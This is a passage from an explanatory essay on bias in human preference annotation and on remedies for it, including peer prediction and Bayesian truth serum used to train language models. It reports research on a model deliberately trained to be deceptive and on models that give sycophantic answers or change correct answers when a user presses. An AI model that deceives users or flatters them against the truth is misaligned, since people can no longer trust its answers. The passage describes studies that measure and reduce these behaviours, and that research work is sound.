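The simplest remedy is to tell annotators whose view to report. Li and colleagues told their participants to rate the prompts according to their own values and judgement. A company that wants annotators to predict what its users prefer could instead describe those users. If it wants both kinds of judgement, it can follow Coyne's advice to divide annotation into separate questions.

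Clear instructions won't help if annotators overlook them or if the pay rewards something else. Consistency checks can't show whether annotators understood the question as intended. For example, one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another practical, and each can apply that meaning with perfect consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues, who give this example, recommend interviewing annotators about how they interpret the criteria and comparing how different groups respond to the same items. The interviews could also reveal whether annotators were thinking of themselves or of users.

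If the company asks annotators both what they prefer and what they expect others to prefer, it could train a separate reward model on each set of answers, then decide openly how much weight to give each model. It would not have to ask both questions about every pair. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of questions would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Adding prediction questions to a similar number of pairs should cost about the same.

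Correcting a dataset afterwards is harder. If a company knew that a share $q$ of annotators had chosen the polite reply by expectation, it could work out the share who really prefer it:

$$p_0=\frac{\bar p-q}{1-q}.$$

If 70% choose the polite reply and $q=0.5$, the corrected share who prefer it is 40%. Estimating $q$ at 0.45 would change that share to 45%, and estimating it at 0.55 would change it to 33%. The correction also assumes that people who answer by expectation have the same tastes as everyone else and always choose the polite reply. Collecting new answers to a clearer question is safer.

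Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the scores themselves. During training, developers would lower the score of each reply that agrees with a user's false belief by just enough to keep such agreement from becoming more common than it was in the original model. They prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but did not test how well it works in practice. The correction requires a reliable way to detect agreement. Politeness is harder to correct for because, unlike agreeing with a false belief, it isn't a mistake. Developers would need to know how much politeness people really want before deciding what to subtract.

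### Truth scores as a training signal

A company could also pay annotators based on their scores under peer prediction or the Bayesian truth serum, although there is little evidence that such payments make people more honest, and the theory fits matters of taste poorly. In 2026, two teams of researchers used such scores to train language models directly, scoring answers from models rather than annotators.

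Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction. Several language models answer the same question, and a separate model, which may be much weaker, estimates how likely one of them is to give its answer. The weaker model then makes a second estimate after receiving another model's answer. That other model's score is

$$\ln P(\text{answer 2}\mid\text{answer 1})-\ln P(\text{answer 2}),$$

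where answer 1 is the one that earns the score. If answer 1 raises the estimated probability of answer 2 from 25% to 50%, it earns $\ln 2\approx0.69$. The researchers repeat this for every pair of models, then train a model to prefer the highest-scoring answers over the lowest-scoring ones.

Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on a model with 8 billion parameters that earlier training had made deceptive. Training with peer prediction restored most of the lost truthfulness, even when the model making the estimates had only 135 million parameters. In a separate test, asking a small model to judge answers directly worked worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still distinguished honest from deceptive models when the size difference was more than a hundredfold.

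*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* applies the Bayesian truth serum to true-or-false questions where a user presses for a particular answer. The researchers sample a group of responses from one model, each containing an answer and a prediction of how many answers in the group will be "true". They calculate truth-serum scores from these and train the model to produce higher-scoring responses, without telling it which answers are correct. The share of answers that the model changed under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Two methods that train on correct answers achieved comparable results with considerably less computing power.

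The proof that honest answers earn a higher reward may not explain this result. The researchers also tried the peer truth serum, a rule that gives a larger reward for matching a rarer answer and does not ask for predictions. It also reduced sycophancy, while two versions of Witkowski and Parkes's rule for small groups did not. The researchers conjecture that the larger reward for rarer answers explains the reduction, but they compared only four rules on one dataset.

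Both sets of experiments used questions with correct answers, so the researchers could check whether the models had become more truthful. With preferences, they would have no correct answer to check against. The truth serum also suits models better than people. All the responses in a group come from the same model and prompt, so the assumption of shared starting beliefs is more plausible than it is for annotators with different experience of users. Training also moves a model toward higher scores whether or not it understands the scoring rule, while an annotator has to believe that honesty will raise their score. This training may reduce sycophancy that arose because annotators chose what they thought users wanted to hear, but the preference data will still contain the same mixture of answers.
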